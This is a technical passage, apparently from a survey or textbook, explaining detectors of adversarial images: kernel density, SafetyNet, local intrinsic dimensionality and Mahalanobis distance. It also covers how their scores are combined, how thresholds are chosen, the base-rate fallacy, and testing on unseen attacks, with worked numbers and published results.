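$$K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|} \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_i) \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Each term is close to 1 if the training image has nearly the same activations as x and close to 0 if it is far away. K(x) is their average, and a low value is suspicious. (Feinman and colleagues drop the division by |X_t| when they apply the formula to activations, which changes nothing if all classes are the same size.)

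The detector needs no training, but it has to store the activations of every training image. For CIFAR-10, it stores 50,000 vectors and compares each new input's activations with the 5,000 from its predicted class.

The designer chooses the layer and the bandwidth σ, which sets how quickly similarity decreases with distance. Suppose the predicted class has three training images. A clean input lies at distances 1, 2 and 3 from them, and an adversarial input at 3, 4 and 5.

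| Bandwidth σ | Clean input | Adversarial input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ | below 10⁻³⁹⁰ |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.042 |
| 100 | 0.9995 | 0.9983 |

With a bandwidth of σ = 2, the estimated density at the clean input is ten times the density at the adversarial one. With σ = 0.1, both densities are practically zero, because the estimate has a narrow spike at each training image and even an ordinary new image falls between the spikes. Taking logarithms recovers the ranking, but the ranking then depends almost entirely on the nearest training image.

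At σ = 100 the two inputs look nearly identical, and the ranking depends on the average squared distance to the whole class. This goes wrong if a class has two separate groups, such as aeroplanes in the air and aeroplanes on the ground, because the overly smooth estimate gives the highest density to an input in the empty space between them.

Feinman and colleagues suggest choosing the bandwidth that makes the training data most probable, which requires no adversarial images. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, instead chose the bandwidth that gave the best detection AUC, averaged over five attacks. The best values were 3.79 for MNIST, 0.26 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The best bandwidth can therefore differ by a factor of nearly 15 between datasets. A detector tuned this way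 is also no longer attack-agnostic, even though its formula does not refer to any attack.

Feinman and colleagues followed a few MNIST digits through the steps of a BIM attack. The density under the true class fell and the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step where the predicted label changed. They expected the attack to move an image towards the wrong class's manifold without reaching it, and the score works only as long as the image doesn't reach that manifold.

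### SafetyNet and discrete codes

In *SafetyNet*, Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017) instead thought that most adversarial images probably lie among real images, since they look real to people, and looked for the abnormality inside the network. They hypothesized that attacks work by producing activation patterns in the late ReLU units that natural images do not produce.

They offered one possible explanation. A ReLU network divides its input space into cells and computes a different linear function in each. There are far more cells than training images, so most cells contain no image, and training does little to limit how large the activations can get there. An attacker can use those large activations to change the label. But to reach such a cell, the input has to cross many boundaries, and some unit switches on or off at each one, so the input ends up with an unusual combination of active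 units.

SafetyNet records only this combination. It compares each late activation with one threshold to get a binary code, or with three to get a code of four levels. With a threshold of 1, activations of 0.2, 1.7, 0 and 3.1 become 0, 1, 0, 1. Lowering the second activation from 1.7 to 1.2 leaves the code unchanged. A support vector machine, a classifier that bases its decision on a weighted set of stored training examples, then scores the code c:

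$$f(c) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\, y_i \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert c - c_i \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) + b$$

The c_i are stored codes, and y_i is +1 if code i came from a clean image and −1 if it came from an adversarial one. Training sets the weights α_i and the constant b. The exponential measures the same kind of similarity as in kernel density, so SafetyNet is in effect a weighted vote among stored codes. Unlike kernel density, it needs adversarial examples, so the designer must choose an attack to supply them, as well as the layer, the thresholds and σ.

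Lu and colleagues tested SafetyNet on CIFAR-10 with a 32-layer ResNet and on ImageNet with VGG19. They used the FGSM, BIM and DeepFool attacks. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the classifier by a linear one and steps towards the nearest class boundary until the label changes. When trained and tested on the same attack, SafetyNet did about as well as an earlier detector that used the continuous activations, so quantising the activations evidently removed little information that mattered for detection.

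The most detailed detection figures for SafetyNet come from SceneProof, a task introduced in the same paper, in which a classifier judges whether a photograph and its depth map together show a real scene. Two SafetyNet detectors were applied to two late layers, and an input was flagged if either detector classified it as adversarial. They caught 90% of the adversarial inputs made from fake scenes and 83% of those made from real ones. They also flagged 19% of the unaltered fake scenes and 13% of the unaltered real ones, which would be a high rate of false alarms for almost any use.

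DeepFool images were the hardest to detect because they only just cross a decision boundary, and such images tend to have more normal codes than those the network misclassifies with high confidence. To catch images near a boundary, Lu and colleagues also rejected any CIFAR-10 image whose second-highest class probability was more than a quarter of the highest. This rule rejected about 7% of clean images.

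The discrete codes were also meant to stop an informed attacker. Small changes to an image usually leave its code unchanged, so the code gives the attacker no gradient to follow. The support vector machine's output is also nearly flat when σ is small, so an attacker who is far from every acceptable code can't tell which direction would help. The squared distance between two binary codes is the number of units that differ. If 2σ² is 8, a stored code that differs in 4 units has a similarity of 0.61, one that differs in 40 has 0.007, and one that differs in 400 has about 10⁻²².

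An attacker could copy the activation code of a clean image and search for an altered image that produces the same code. Lu and colleagues sketch a proof that this search is intractable. A unit might switch on when some input value is near 0 or near 1 and stay off in between, so the images that produce a given code can form disconnected regions.

This argument claims too much. Separate islands make the search non-convex, so an attacker moving in small steps may get stuck, but fooling an ordinary classifier is also a non-convex problem, and attackers routinely solve it. An attacker also needs only one acceptable image and can replace the code's step functions with smooth curves that have gradients. Lu and colleagues tried this on SceneProof and considered the attack a failure, though it raised the share of fake scenes that one SafetyNet detector accepted as real from 9.7% to 16.3%.

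In their CIFAR-10 results, 18.7% of the images from an L2 attack on both classifier and detector were misclassified and undetected. That figure is low mostly because the attack was poor at fooling the two together. About 70% of the attempts never changed the label, and the detector missed 63% of the images that did fool the classifier. A better attack might succeed more often. Katzir and Elovici, whose nearest-neighbour step also has no gradient, regarded hiding gradients as necessary for a defence but not sufficient.

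### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues argued that density can miss what is odd about an adversarial image, and measured how the number of neighbours grows with distance instead. Doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by 4, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 8. The exponent, 2 or 3, is the dimension. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) applies the same idea to data. If F(r) is the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of x, then

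$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{r\, F'(r)}{F(r)}$$

For points spread evenly over an m-dimensional sheet, F(r) is proportional to r^m near a point on the sheet, and the formula gives m. In practice one has only a sample, so the detector finds the k nearest neighbours of x, at distances r₁ up to r_k, and estimates

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

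If four neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, dividing by the largest gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The natural logarithms of these ratios average −0.592, so the estimate is about 1.7. For distances of 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the logarithms average −0.080 and the estimate is about 12.5.

In the first case, the number of neighbours grows gradually with distance, as it would around a point on a line or a surface. In the second, there are none until a distance of 3.4, and then there are four at almost the same distance. This is typical of a high-dimensional space, where most of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. Ma and colleagues took a high value to mean that the input had left the low-dimensional region of its class. An attacker can change every pixel and so can use all the dimensions of the input space. Ma and colleagues also expected the neighbours of an adversarial image to come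 from several classes' manifolds, which together span more dimensions than any one of them.

A high estimate can also arise simply because the input lies off the data manifold. For example, if four training points lie on a straight line at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 units from an input on that line, the estimate is 1.7. Moving the input 5 units perpendicular to the line changes the distances to 5.10, 5.39, 5.83 and 6.40 and raises the estimate to 8.1, although the training data are still one-dimensional. A score that reflects this displacement is just as useful for detection, but it doesn't measure the dimension of any region.

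For each input, Ma and colleagues looked for the k nearest neighbours in a random batch of 100 clean training images, so the detector doesn't need to store the whole training set. They used k = 20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and k = 30 for SVHN. They repeated the search at every layer, counting operations such as pooling and dropout as layers, which gave 26 numbers per image on CIFAR-10. A logistic regression trained on clean, noisy and adversarial images combined these numbers into one score. They chose both k and the bandwidth for the best AUC on adversarial images, though performance was less sensitive to k.

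A batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images contains about ten from each class, so an image's 20 nearest neighbours must include some from other classes. For a clean image, roughly half the neighbours may be close and the rest far away, which gives a low estimate. An image that lies between classes has no close group, so its estimate is high. The score may therefore depend more on how the classes cluster than the theory suggests. Ma and colleagues acknowledged that the estimate is unstable on such a small sample and relied on the regression to compensate. Batches of 1,000 gave better results.

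The comparison of the detectors used three small convolutional networks. BIM appears twice, once stopped at the first wrong label and once run for a fixed 50 steps. The figures are AUCs.

| Dataset | Score | Fast gradient | BIM, stopped | BIM, 50 steps | JSMA | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Kernel density | 78.12% | 98.14% | 98.61% | 68.77% | 95.15% |
| MNIST | LID | 96.89% | 99.60% | 99.83% | 92.24% | 99.24% |
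| CIFAR-10 | Kernel density | 64.92% | 68.38% | 98.70% | 85.77% | 91.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | LID | 82.38% | 82.51% | 99.78% | 95.87% | 98.94% |
| SVHN | Kernel density | 70.39% | 77.18% | 99.57% | 86.46% | 87.41% |
| SVHN | LID | 97.61% | 87.55% | 99.72% | 95.07% | 97.60% |

LID did better than kernel density in all 15 comparisons. Kernel density was close behind on the long BIM attack but far behind on the single-step attack, and on CIFAR-10 its single-step result was not much better than guessing. Both scores did worse on CIFAR-10 when BIM stopped at the boundary, as one would expect when images have moved only a little.

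These figures come from attacks at their default settings, and Ma and colleagues called the detector a proof of concept. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces of Adversarial Examples*, soon reported problems when they varied the attack's confidence, and found LID ineffective when they made the images on a different network. (The Lu here is Pei-Hsuan Lu; Jiajun Lu led the work on SafetyNet.)

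The layer-by-layer results supported the preference for late layers. On CIFAR-10, the LID of C&W images could be distinguished from that of clean images only in the fully connected layers near the end, and most clearly at the softmax output. In *DLA*, Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019) likewise built a detector using only the fully connected layers, arguing that their activation patterns carry security-relevant information.

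### Mahalanobis distance

Kernel density and LID both use straight-line distance, which treats all directions alike, but activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. Suppose a class's activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another. An input 10 units from the class mean is ordinary if it lies along the first axis but very unusual if it lies along the second, and straight-line distance is 10 in both cases. Mahalanobis distance divides by the standard deviation in each direction, which gives 1 along the first axis and 10 along the second.

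Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into a detector for adversarial images and also for images of the wrong kind, such as a house number shown to an animal classifier. If f(x) is a layer's activations, μ_c the mean for class c and Σ a covariance matrix shared by all classes, the score is

$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\left(f(x) - \mu_c\right)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \left(f(x) - \mu_c\right)$$

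The score is minus the squared distance from the input's activations to the nearest class mean, so a very negative score is suspicious. To estimate the covariance Σ, one subtracts the class mean from each training image's activations and pools the differences across all classes.

Lee and colleagues justified the formula by assuming that each class's activations follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, with its own mean and the common Σ. If β_c is how frequent class c is, Bayes' rule then gives

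$$P(c \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1} f(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log \beta_c\right)$$

The term that is quadratic in f(x) is the same for every class, so it cancels. This leaves a linear function of the activations inside an exponential, which is the form a softmax layer computes. They inferred that a network trained with softmax might have Gaussian activations.

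This infers the distribution from the softmax form, but other distributions lead to the same form, and Lee and colleagues said only "might". As evidence, they found that labelling each image by its nearest class mean was about as accurate as the network's own softmax. This shows that the means are well separated. But a detector depends on the tails of the distribution, where unusual clean images and adversarial ones both fall, and we can learn little about the tails from classification accuracy.

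The method stores only the class means and the covariance matrix, which come to about 267,000 numbers for a layer with 512 values and ten classes. Storing the activations of all 50,000 training images would take 25.6 million. Lee and colleagues kept the matrices small by averaging each channel of a convolutional layer to one number.

Before measuring the distance, the detector also moves every pixel value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises M(x), which is an FGSM step in reverse. In the paper's experiments, this separated clean from abnormal inputs more clearly. The detector also computes the score at the end of each block of layers and adds the results with weights from a logistic regression. Choosing ε and fitting the weights both require labelled examples of abnormal inputs.

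With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the last layer alone rejected 54.5% of house-number photographs. The two additions together raised this to 96.4%.

For adversarial images, they fitted the regression on one tenth of the test images and evaluated it on the rest, using the same attack for both. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet, the AUCs were as follows.

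| Score | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density with top softmax value | 81.21% | 82.28% | 81.07% | 55.93% |
| LID | 99.69% | 96.28% | 88.51% | 82.23% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.94% | 99.57% | 91.57% | 95.84% |

Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with the DenseNet network and with the SVHN and CIFAR-100 datasets. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Mahalanobis distance performed best in 23 of the 24 combinations of network, dataset and attack. The scores in the FGSM column are nearly perfect partly because the attack is crude. On this ResNet, the average L-infinity change was 0.25 for FGSM and 0.08 for C&W, yet the classifier still labeled 24% of the FGSM images correctly.

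Ma and colleagues reported an AUC of 98.94% for LID on C&W images from CIFAR-10, but Lee and colleagues reported 82.23% for the same dataset and type of attack. Lee's group used a more accurate classifier (93.7% against 84.6%), computed LID only at the ends of blocks, and trained the regression on a smaller share of the images. Neither paper shows which of these differences mattered. The gap of nearly 17 points is larger than most of the differences between methods that either paper reports. Comparing AUCs across papers is therefore risky, because they depend on the network and attack settings as well as the detector.

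Lee and colleagues also found less reason to prefer late layers. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis scores from earlier blocks often did better than those from the final features, including on DeepFool images, whereas early layers had been useless with LID. The best layer evidently depends on the score, and perhaps on the network and attack too. This is a practical reason to measure at several layers and learn their weights from the data.

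Mahalanobis distance has remained in use. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls it a standard scoring function for adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs.

### What each score counts as unusual

The four scores differ in what makes an input unusual. Kernel density is computed only from training images of the class the network predicts, and is low when few of them are near the input. Mahalanobis distance is measured to the nearest class mean, even if the network predicted another class, and a displacement counts as large only in directions where activations vary little. LID uses no class labels and depends only on the relative distances to an input's neighbours, so an input is unusual if those distances are all about equal. SafetyNet records only which thresholds the activations exceed, and an input is unusual if the resulting code is more like the stored adversarial codes than the clean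 ones.

Kernel density and LID can therefore rank two inputs in opposite orders. If an input's neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 move to a tenth of those distances, its LID stays at about 12.5, because LID depends only on the ratios between distances. With a bandwidth of 2, its average similarity to those four neighbours is now 0.97. An input with neighbours at 1, 2, 3 and 4 has an average similarity of 0.32 and an LID of 1.7. The first input looks more normal by kernel density but more suspicious by LID. Ma and colleagues constructed a similar case with one normal and one adversarial point. Both had 50 neighbours within the same radius, the same average distance to them and the same kernel density of 0.92, but the estimated LID was 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

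When kernel density and Mahalanobis distance give different results, either one can be wrong. In the class with aeroplanes in the air and on the ground, an input midway between the two groups resembles nothing in the training set. Kernel density with a well-chosen bandwidth gives it a low density, but Mahalanobis distance would miss it because it is close to the class mean. A clean image far out along a direction in which the whole class varies widely has an unremarkable Mahalanobis distance, but kernel density would raise a false alarm because the image has few close neighbours.

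## Combining scores and setting a threshold

If two scores rank the same inputs in different orders, a detector that uses both may catch attacks that either score alone would miss. Feinman and colleagues used logistic regression to weight and combine kernel density in the last hidden layer and the dropout variance U(x). Ma and colleagues and Lee and colleagues later used the same method to combine scores from different layers.

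### Where an adversarial image can land

Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat so that the network labels it a dog. Feinman and colleagues assumed that the altered picture lies off the data manifold, and they distinguished three cases:

- **Far from the dogs.** The picture's activations are a long way from those of the training dogs. Its density under the dog class is low, so the density score should catch it.
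- **Near the dogs and near the boundary.** The density may look normal. But dropout moves the boundary between cats and dogs a little on each pass, so the passes should disagree and the uncertainty score should catch the picture.
- **Near the dogs and far from the boundary.** The picture lies in a "pocket", a hollow that the dog manifold bends around. Density looks normal and the passes agree.

In the first two cases, density and uncertainty were each meant to detect inputs that the other misses. There is no obvious reason for either score to flag an image in a pocket, and Feinman and colleagues acknowledged that such an image would be very difficult to detect. They did not measure how often each case occurs, so the geometry explains why combining the scores might help but not how much it should help.

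### From two scores to one

Write u for an input's uncertainty and d for minus the logarithm of its density, so that a high value of either is suspicious. The detector first standardises both, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which puts them on a common scale. Logistic regression then computes

$$P(\text{adversarial} \mid u, d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_u u + w_d d)}}$$

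Training finds the constant w₀ and the weights w_u and w_d that make the labels of the training examples most probable. To get those examples, Feinman and colleagues applied each of their attacks to every training image that the network classified correctly, then labelled the results adversarial and the originals clean.

With the invented values w₀ = −1, w_u = 1 and w_d = 2, an input with average density (d = 0) and uncertainty two standard deviations above the mean (u = 2) gets a probability of 0.73. So does an input with average uncertainty (u = 0) and d = 1. If the second input's uncertainty falls to u = −1, its probability drops to 0.50. When w_u is positive, low uncertainty always counts as evidence that an input is harmless, however unusual its density.

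The same method works for any number of scores. Lee and colleagues point out that training should push the weight of an uninformative layer close to zero, so a designer can include every layer without knowing which ones matter. But the weights depend on the training examples, and a layer with a weight near zero might still help detect an attack that those examples don't include.

### The experiment

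Feinman and colleagues trained one convolutional network on each of three datasets. On clean images, accuracy was 98.7% for MNIST, 92.2% for SVHN and 82.6% for CIFAR-10. The uncertainty score used 50 dropout passes, each switching off units with probability 0.5.

They used four attacks: FGSM, BIM, JSMA and the L0 version of C&W. As in Ma and colleagues' comparison, they ran two versions of BIM, one that stopped at the first wrong label and one that continued well past the decision boundary. They attacked only test images the network had classified correctly, since an attacker has no reason to alter an image that is already misclassified.

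They also made a noisy counterpart for each adversarial image. For FGSM and BIM they added random noise with the same average L2 size as the attack, and for JSMA and C&W they flipped the same number of pixels at random. The detector had to accept the noisy images as well as the clean ones. Without this requirement, a detector that responded to any disturbance of the pixels could have scored well.

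The AUCs for the combined detector were as follows.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 90.57% | 72.23% | 89.04% |
| BIM, stopped | 97.23% | 81.05% | 82.12% |
| BIM, continued | 82.06% | 95.41% | 99.91% |
| JSMA | 98.13% | 91.52% | 91.34% |
| C&W | 97.94% | 92.17% | 92.82% |
| All attacks together | 92.59% | 85.54% | 90.20% |

In their plots, the combination also did better than either score alone. But the AUC varied widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10 it ranged from 72.23% for FGSM to 95.41% for the longer BIM attack, so the overall AUC would have been lower if the test had contained more FGSM images. The hardest attack to detect was the longer BIM on MNIST, FGSM on CIFAR-10 and the shorter BIM on SVHN.

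The size of the perturbation doesn't explain the spread. On CIFAR-10, FGSM changed the images by an average L2 distance of 2.74 and the shorter BIM attack by only 0.48, yet the FGSM images were harder to detect.

### When uncertainty points the other way

Feinman and colleagues also compared each adversarial image with its original. They counted how often the attack raised the uncertainty and how often it lowered the density, the two changes the detector is designed to detect.

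| Attack | CIFAR-10: uncertainty rose | CIFAR-10: density fell | MNIST: uncertainty rose | MNIST: density fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 74.7% | 70.1% | 92.2% | 95.6% |
| BIM, stopped | 83.4% | 76.4% | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| BIM, continued | 4.0% | 98.8% | 60.7% | 90.5% |
| JSMA | 93.5% | 91.5% | 98.7% | 98.5% |
| C&W | 92.9% | 92.4% | 98.5% | 98.4% |

On CIFAR-10, uncertainty rose for 83.4% of images when BIM stopped at the decision boundary, but for only 4.0% when the attack continued past it. Near the boundary, predictions vary across dropout passes, but many steps later nearly all the passes give the same wrong answer, as they did under PGD in Feng and colleagues' tests. Feinman and colleagues concluded that uncertainty "is generally increased" and that both scores are reliable indicators. This conclusion fits four of the table's five rows, but not the row for the longer BIM attack.

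Density made up for the failure here, falling for 98.8% of the longer-BIM images on CIFAR-10, perhaps because the attack pushed their activations beyond those of any training image in the wrong class. On MNIST, density fell less often under this attack than under any other, and uncertainty rose for only 60.7% of images, which is consistent with the detector having its lowest MNIST AUC on this attack. The two scores compensated for each other, but the method doesn't guarantee that one will work when the other fails.

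The reversal also matters for the regression, because w_u has one sign for all inputs. If most of the training attacks raise uncertainty, w_u will probably be positive, and the low uncertainty of a longer-BIM image will make the regression less likely to flag it. A regression trained only on longer-BIM images could learn the opposite sign. The paper doesn't make clear whether one regression handled all the attacks on a dataset or each attack had its own. The 95.41% would be less impressive if each attack had its own.

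Giving a score the wrong sign can badly damage a detector's performance. In *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Chen and Wu (2022) trained a logistic regression to detect adversarial brain recordings from the dropout uncertainty score alone. For one network, the regression's AUC on C&W inputs was 77.48% when they trained it on C&W and 22.51% when they trained it on FGSM. For a second network, the AUCs were 74.85% and 25.22%. Each pair adds up to about 100%, as happens when one ranking is the reverse of the other. The score evidently separated C&W inputs from clean ones equally well both times, but training on FGSM gave it the wrong sign for detecting C&W.

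### Oblivious to the attack?

Feinman and colleagues call their method "oblivious to the attack algorithm". They criticise an earlier detector by Metzen and colleagues, a small network trained on adversarial images, because its training covers only some possible attacks.

Their own regression is open to the same criticism. They trained it on the same four attacks they used to test it, so the AUCs in their table do not measure performance on an unfamiliar attack or against an informed attacker. Carlini and Wagner later evaded the detector by targeting it directly. "Oblivious" does fit the two scores, whose formulas don't depend on any attack. The regression also depends less on its training attacks than Metzen's detector does, because it fits only three numbers, far fewer than a whole network, but one of the three is w_u, whose sign depends on the attack.

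A designer who wants to build the detector without adversarial examples can give each score its own threshold and reject an input if either score exceeds its threshold. If each threshold rejects 2.5% of clean inputs, the pair rejects at most 5%. This rule can reject an input with low density even when its uncertainty is low. However, it misses inputs that are moderately suspicious on both scores, which a regression can catch by adding the evidence from the two.

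### Setting the threshold on clean data

The AUC covers every possible threshold, but a working detector needs one. The usual way to choose it is to decide what share of clean inputs one can afford to reject, and read the threshold off a set of clean images that played no part in training:

1. Compute the combined score for each held-out clean image.
2. Sort the scores from most to least suspicious.
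3. For a 5% false-positive rate on 10,000 images, put the threshold just below the 500th score.

Setting the threshold this way requires no adversarial images, even if training the regression did. The true-positive rate then depends on the attack, and the designer can only estimate it by trying attacks.

The held-out images should be a fair sample of what the detector will receive, including images the classifier gets wrong. Feinman and colleagues left misclassified images out of their comparison, although these made up 17.4% of the clean CIFAR-10 test images. Katzir and Elovici found that misclassified clean images were far more common among their detector's false alarms than among clean images in general. A threshold set only on correctly classified images will therefore tend to reject more clean inputs than planned. Some of those rejections are welcome because the classifier's label was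 wrong, but someone still has to deal with them.

The threshold also should not be chosen using the same images that are used to report the results. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, list this among ten common mistakes and recommend tuning on a separate validation set. They add that a threshold picked from a curve on test data may be hard to reproduce in practice, because real inputs are more varied.

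A single global threshold can treat classes differently. Suppose the activations of clean cats are widely spread and those of clean trucks are tightly clustered, so that cats generally have lower densities. A threshold that rejects 5% of all clean images might reject 9% of the cats and 1% of the trucks. An altered image that the network labels a truck could then lie well outside the truck cluster and still pass. To avoid this, the designer can set a separate threshold for each predicted class, so that each rejects 5% of the clean images assigned to that class. The thresholds have to use the predicted class because an incoming image's true class is unknown. This makes the threshold stricter for trucks and more lenient for cats, so an attacker may find it easier to aim for cats.

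Per-class thresholds also need more data. With a target of 5% and 10,000 held-out images, chance alone puts the real false-positive rate between about 4.6% and 5.4%. With 1,000 images for one class, the range is roughly 3.6% to 6.4%. With 50 images, the share each of 1,000 classes would get from a held-out set of 50,000, the range is near zero to 11%. Lower targets are harder still, because at 0.1% even a global threshold set on 10,000 images depends on the ten most suspicious ones.

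### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

A 5% false-positive rate sounds tolerable and is a common setting in published results. Suppose a detector with that rate catches 90% of adversarial inputs, and that one input in 1,000 is adversarial. Out of a million inputs:

- 1,000 are adversarial, and the detector flags 900 of them.
- 999,000 are clean, and the detector flags 5% of them, or 49,950.

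That makes 50,850 alarms, of which 900 are real, or 1.8%. At one minute per alarm, checking them all would take nearly 850 hours.

The general formula comes from Bayes' rule. If π is the share of inputs that are adversarial, and TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1 - \pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

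Ignoring π is known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the formula to software that watches computer logs for break-ins. Its example is a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions that affect ten records each. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught 70% of intrusions at the same false-positive rate, that share would fall only to 58%, so the false-positive rate matters far more than the detection rate.

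The same is true of the image detector. Catching all 1,000 adversarial inputs instead of 900 would raise precision from 1.8% to just under 2%. Cutting false alarms raises precision much more, as the next table shows with the detection rate held at 90%.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 8.3% |
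| 0.1% | 999 | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 90.0% |

In practice the detection rate would fall too, because a stricter threshold lets more attacks through. How fast it falls depends on the detector, and the AUC predicts this poorly. When Lee and colleagues tested detectors on house-number photographs, one version of the Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 93.92% but caught only 54.51% of the photographs at a 5% false-positive rate. Two other versions had AUCs of 98.37% and 98.30%, and the second caught slightly more photographs than the first despite its lower AUC.

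The lower rows of the table may also be unattainable. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning intrusion detectors raised false alarms on about 1 in 100 harmless events, with rare exceptions reaching 1 in 1,000. Those detectors monitor network traffic, but image detectors with AUCs between 85% and 93% are unlikely to do better.

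### Choosing an operating point

The regression's output needs the same correction for rarity. If half its training examples were adversarial, an output of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in a population where half the inputs are attacks. Where one input in 1,000 is an attack, dividing those odds by 999 gives a probability of about 0.9%. The output would have to reach 0.999 for an attack to be as likely as not, so the default threshold of 0.5 in most software makes little sense here.

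The choice of threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm does. In the worked example, the detector rejects about 55 clean inputs for every attack it stops, so using it at that threshold is better than having no detector only if a successful attack does more than 55 times as much harm as a false alarm. That could easily be true for a building-access system that can request a second photograph, but it is much less likely for a service that has to pay someone to review every rejected picture.

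Operators may also start to ignore a detector that raises too many false alarms, and they then miss real attacks however high its true-positive rate. Axelsson cites research on operators in power stations and paper mills which suggests that most would stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings were false. When a detector reports to a person, this is a reason to accept a lower detection rate in return for far fewer false alarms.

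A 5% false-positive rate is easier to justify if a rejection only triggers a second, slower check. Of a million inputs, the first detector accepts 949,150 and sends the other 50,850 to the second check. The accepted inputs include 100 adversarial ones, about a tenth of the original proportion. If the second check also catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of clean inputs, and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, it raises 810 real alarms and about 2,500 false ones, so nearly a quarter of the alarms are real. Independence is an optimistic assumption, though, because a clean image that is hard for the classifier may well look suspicious to both detectors.

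## Testing on attacks the designer did not use

Many of the detection scores so far come from detectors trained on one attack and tested on other images made by the same attack. A real attacker can use a different one. Researchers can measure the effect of switching attacks by testing on an attack left out of training, but the test is fair only if that attack didn't influence the detector in some other way.

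### How attacks influence a detector

An attack can influence a detector through the hypothesis behind a feature, settings tuned on attacked images, and labelled attack examples in the training set.

Researchers rely on a hypothesis when they decide what to measure. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes SafetyNet as based on the hypothesis that adversarial and clean images produce different ReLU patterns in the late layers. If a new attack produces ordinary patterns, more training data won't help, because the patterns don't distinguish its images from clean ones. Dropout uncertainty has a similar limit, since it can only expose images on which the model's predictions vary across dropout passes.

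The influence of tuned settings is harder to see. Ma and colleagues used all their attacks to choose LID's neighbour count k and the kernel-density bandwidth, and Lee and colleagues used labelled abnormal images to set ε, the size of the change their detector makes to each input before scoring it. A reader can't tell from a setting such as k = 20 which attacks were used to choose it.

Labelled adversarial examples influence the detector most directly. A logistic regression or support vector machine trained on them uses whatever separates them from clean images, including peculiarities of the attack that produced them.

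| Detector | Hypothesis: adversarial inputs have... | Settings that attacks can influence | Labelled attack examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout uncertainty alone | passes that disagree | few (dropout rate, number of passes) | none |
| Density combined with uncertainty | low density or high uncertainty | bandwidth, unless fitted to clean data | yes, for the regression |
| SafetyNet | unusual codes in late layers | layer, thresholds, σ | yes, for the support vector machine |
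| LID | neighbours at nearly equal distances | neighbour count k | yes, for the layer weights |
| Mahalanobis distance | activations far from every class mean | added change ε | yes, for the layer weights |

A detector that depends on attacks in fewer ways isn't necessarily better. Dropout uncertainty with a threshold set on clean images depends on little besides the hypothesis that adversarial images make the model more uncertain. That hypothesis was wrong for PGD in Feng and colleagues' tests, where the entropy version rated PGD images as safer than clean ones.

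### The same features with different weights

Suppose a designer combines two scores standardised on clean inputs. Here u is dropout uncertainty and d is density itself, so a low d is suspicious. A regression trained on attacks that stop near the class boundary gives

$$s = 1.5\,u - 1.0\,d$$

and the designer flags any input with s above 1. The numbers are invented.

An input at (u, d) = (1.5, −0.5) scores 2.25 + 0.5 = 2.75, and the detector flags it. An input at (−1.2, −0.6) scores −1.8 + 0.6 = −1.2 and passes, even though its density is lower than the first input's. Its low uncertainty outweighs its low density in the score, which can happen when BIM continues far past the boundary.

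Different training attacks would have given different weights. A regression trained on images like the second input might have given

$$s = -0.5\,u - 2.0\,d$$

With this formula, the second input scores 1.8 and the first scores 0.25, so the detector now catches the second and misses the first. The designer chose the same two features both times.

If the designer trains on both kinds of image, the regression may give uncertainty almost no weight and rely on density, because a positive weight on uncertainty helps with the first input and hurts with the second. To catch both inputs by density alone, the designer would have to flag everything with d at or below −0.5. If clean densities follow a bell curve, that would reject about 31% of clean inputs. A more flexible classifier could flag both very high and very low uncertainty, but it would have to be trained on both kinds of attack.

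### Holding out an attack

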